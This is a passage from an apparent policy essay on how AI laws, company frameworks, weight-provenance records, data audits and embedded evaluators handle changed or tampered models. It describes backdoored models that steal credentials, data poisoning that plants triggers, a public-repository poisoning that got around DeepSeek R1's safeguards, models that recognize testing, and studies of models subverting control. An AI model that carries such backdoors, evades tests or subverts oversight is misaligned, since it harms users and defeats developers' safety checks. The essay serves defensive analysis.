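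New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

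| Rule | Main requirement | Role of outsiders | Effect of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Review of the report in some cases | Two executives decide |
| OpenAI | Capability tests before covered deployments | Testing if OpenAI thinks it necessary | Release waits for adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Capability tests, then a safety case above a threshold | Testing at the company's discretion | Release waits for internal approval |
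| EU Code | Risk assessment and model evaluations | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | No release until the signatory finds the risk acceptable |
| State laws | Published framework and incident reports | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | No pass mark |

In every row where a bad result can delay a release, the developer judges when the problem is solved. Outsiders often have limited access. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests one. The reviewers get a nearly complete copy of the report and have 30 days to comment, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model.

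### When a changed model needs a new test

Under some rules, whether a change matters depends on how much computing power it took. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

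Few of the changes in earlier sections come anywhere near this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so the original run took around 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7 × 10²³ operations. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³, which someone fine-tuning all the weights would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach.

The table compares this threshold with some changes to a model of the same size. The estimates for the edits are based on a single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second throughout. The estimate for the attack on unlearning is based on 1,000 tokens per example and counts all 128 examples at each of the 16 steps, which probably overstates the compute.

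| Change | Operations | The threshold is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that restores unlearned biology | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 2.4 million |
| 3,000 edits with CrispEdit (3 minutes) | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 million |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17,000 |
| 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit (6 hours) | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 11,000 |

Replacing a single neuron or rounding the weights needs no training. Even if the Commission made the threshold a thousand times lower, it would not catch any of these changes. The guideline is meant to decide who should bear the legal duties for a model. Compute suits that purpose because it is a reasonable guide to how much of the model somebody built, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behavior has changed.

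Company frameworks used to have similar triggers. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which also counts improvements in training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

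Scheduled reports eventually cover small changes, but the delay can be long. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If someone edits a deployed model just after that date, the next report that has to cover the edited version could appear about seven months later.

Other triggers depend on the developer's judgment. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. OpenAI's framework covers new frontier models, important changes in how people can use a model (such as releasing its weights), and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. An edit that plants a backdoor need not make the model more capable, so it could easily fall outside both rules.

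OpenAI also ordinarily requires no further safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes, distills or quantizes from a model below the High threshold, unless there is reason to believe that their capability has increased significantly. This is sensible for most models, since quantizing, which rounds a model's weights, usually makes it slightly worse. But if a model was below the threshold only because of unlearning, quantizing it or training it further could bring the capability back. A developer who doesn't know this may trust the original score and see no reason to test again.

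Under SB 53, each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Signatories to the EU Code have to update their assessments if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially, for example through further training. A backdoor could count as such a change, but only if the company knows about it, so an employee's secret edit to the weights would not lead to a new evaluation.

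A stricter rule could require a new test after any change to the weights. This would catch ordinary damage sooner, including the kind that AlphaEdit and unlearning can cause. But a backdoored model would pass again if the attacker chose a trigger outside the test suite, so a developer needs a different kind of evidence for backdoors.

### Three claims about a model

A release decision can rest on the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that it behaves acceptably, or that nobody has tampered with it. Any one of these claims can be true of a model when the other two are false. The smaller models in SilentCall, for example, were far too weak to cross a threshold for catastrophic cyberattacks, but they had been tampered with and stole credentials.

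To show that a model lacks a capability, evaluators have to try hard to bring it out and fail. Refusals are no evidence, because the knowledge may still be there. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and its framework also suggests fine-tuning if the company plans to release the weights. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use the model. The tampering attacks by Che and colleagues are a good argument for this approach.

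Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

To show that a model behaves acceptably, evaluators need tests that resemble real use and a search for the worst cases. A hidden trigger can defeat both, and so can a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this ability as one reason not to rely on tests of the final checkpoint.

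Evidence that nobody has tampered with a model has to come mainly from its history: what data went into it, who changed the weights, and whether the file in use is the one that evaluators tested. Auditing the weights can add to this evidence, but an efficient audit would miss the kind of backdoor that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. They argue that it gets too little attention compared with keeping weights secret and services running. Unlike an outage, a hidden change may cost a company nothing for years.

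Current rules address tampering in part. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification. But the law lists an unauthorized modification as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. The industry recommendations in Anthropic's policy go further. Once a model can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks its developer should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not cause a catastrophe by using or modifying it. However, Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

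### Checking where the weights came from

The simplest safeguard is a signed hash. After testing a model, the developer computes a hash of its weights and signs it with a private key. Before loading the model, a server computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. If even one weight has changed, the hashes will almost certainly differ, and the server can refuse to load the file. An attacker who replaced both the weights and the published hash would still need the private key to make the new hash pass.

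Unlike the compute triggers, this check needs no threshold. But if the weights already contained a backdoor when the developer signed the hash, the signature will certify the backdoored model.

A developer can also make a model's earlier history traceable by recording every step that produced it. Suppose a company trains a model, fine-tunes it, corrects some facts and rounds its weights to 4 bits. For each step, it records the hashes of the input and output checkpoints, the code and data used, and who approved the change. An auditor can then work backward from the released file, checking that each step's input hash matches the output hash of the step before it. If they don't match, somebody changed the weights between those steps without recording it.

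The auditor can also repeat some of the steps. Rounding is easy to check this way, because the same method applied to the same weights should give the same file. Training is much harder to check, partly because it is expensive to repeat. Small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations can also change the weights slightly, so even a correct rerun may not match the recorded hash.

These records are only useful if an attacker can't rewrite them, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, strict access controls, and programs to detect insider threats. In October 2024, Anthropic described some similar measures in plans it called non-binding, including approval by several people for access to model weights, mandatory code review, and provenance records for software packages. Its current policy includes a plan to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search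 them for security threats, suspicious behavior by insiders, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude. This search could reveal a secret edit if the edit left a trace in the logs.

None of this helps if an authorized training run used poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They also report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data for DeepSeek R1 and let users get around the model's safeguards.

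Auditors could search the training data for such documents, but reading a random sample is unlikely to find them. If 250 documents in a dataset of a billion are poisoned, a sample of a million has only about a 22% chance of including at least one. By the reasoning behind the 3/N bound, an auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognize the poisoned one.

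An automated filter can check the whole dataset, but an attacker who knows how it works may be able to write text that gets past it. Records of where each document came from may not reveal the first bad document, but once someone finds it, the developer can use the records to trace others from the same source and work out which models were trained on them.

Data audits and records of weight changes can detect different attacks. A stealth edit to one neuron uses no training data, so a data audit would miss it, but a complete record of weight changes would show it. If an attacker poisons the training data instead, the record would look normal because the company approved the training run.

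Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditing the finished model's behavior and weights, and monitoring the model in use, as the monitor that caught SilentCall's hidden uploads did. Monitoring allows for the possibility that nobody may ever be certain that a model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne consider all these defenses seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will be enough to fund the necessary work.

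### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who can only send prompts cannot check a company's logs or training data. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend placing independent evaluators inside companies, with as much access as staff who do similar work. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

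Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements of this kind in the fall of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

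OpenAI's program is more limited. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. OpenAI offers access according to what each assessment needs, which may include checkpoints, source code and training data (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

For example, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for problems such as deception. They can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access. They can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may ask them to redact non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, and a committee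 of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to start the program voluntarily.

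Evaluators' ability to detect tampering depends mostly on which records they can see. Someone with access to checkpoints and logs could confirm that the model on OpenAI's servers is the one that passed the tests, and look for unexplained changes. OpenAI's partners have not announced any plans to do this. Their assessments mostly concern misaligned behavior that arises in training. For example, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out to investigate whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control, and whether they attempt it during internal use. METR will study samples of checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This might reveal a sudden unexplained change, but only if the samples include checkpoints from before and after it.

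Embedded evaluators also depend on the company for most of what they see. If an insider has altered the logs, the evaluators will read the altered version. Keeping copies of the signed hashes outside the company would make such changes much harder to hide.

### The case for keeping behavioral gates

Records of a model's history can't replace tests of its behavior. A model may give people instructions for making a weapon even if every change to it was authorized, signed and fully documented. Most faults don't come from an attacker. When RMU made a model answer harmless questions with gibberish, or thousands of fact edits weakened a model's refusals, a complete record of the changes would have contained nothing suspicious, so someone had to question the model to find the fault.

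Behavioral tests also require fairly few resources. A developer can run an automated suite on each new checkpoint, and an outsider can run the same suite without seeing the weights. Some alternatives require far more. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. A fixed suite also allows comparisons between companies and over time, whereas reports from two embedded teams with different access and questions may be hard to compare.

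A failed test usually provides much stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose 5% of the models tested before release have some fault, and a test detects it 60% of the time but also flags 1% of the sound models. A failure then raises the probability of the fault from 5% to 76%, while a pass lowers it only to about 2%. Evaluators can also read the failed response, repeat the test and often settle whether the fault is real, but they can't do anything comparable with a pass.

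A pass may be worthless as evidence about a well-hidden backdoor, but the same test can still find other faults.

Tests also make an attack harder, because an attacker who knows the owner will test the model has to avoid side effects, which not every attacker will manage. These side effects include the accuracy lost by Choudhary and colleagues' image classifiers and the hidden calls that SilentCall occasionally produces without the trigger.

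A pass may give people too much confidence, especially when a company presents it to a regulator as proof that a model is safe. The company can reduce this risk by publishing the hash of the tested file with the result and stating which of the three claims the result supports. If the hash changes, the company can rerun the quick tests immediately while someone finds out who changed the weights and why.
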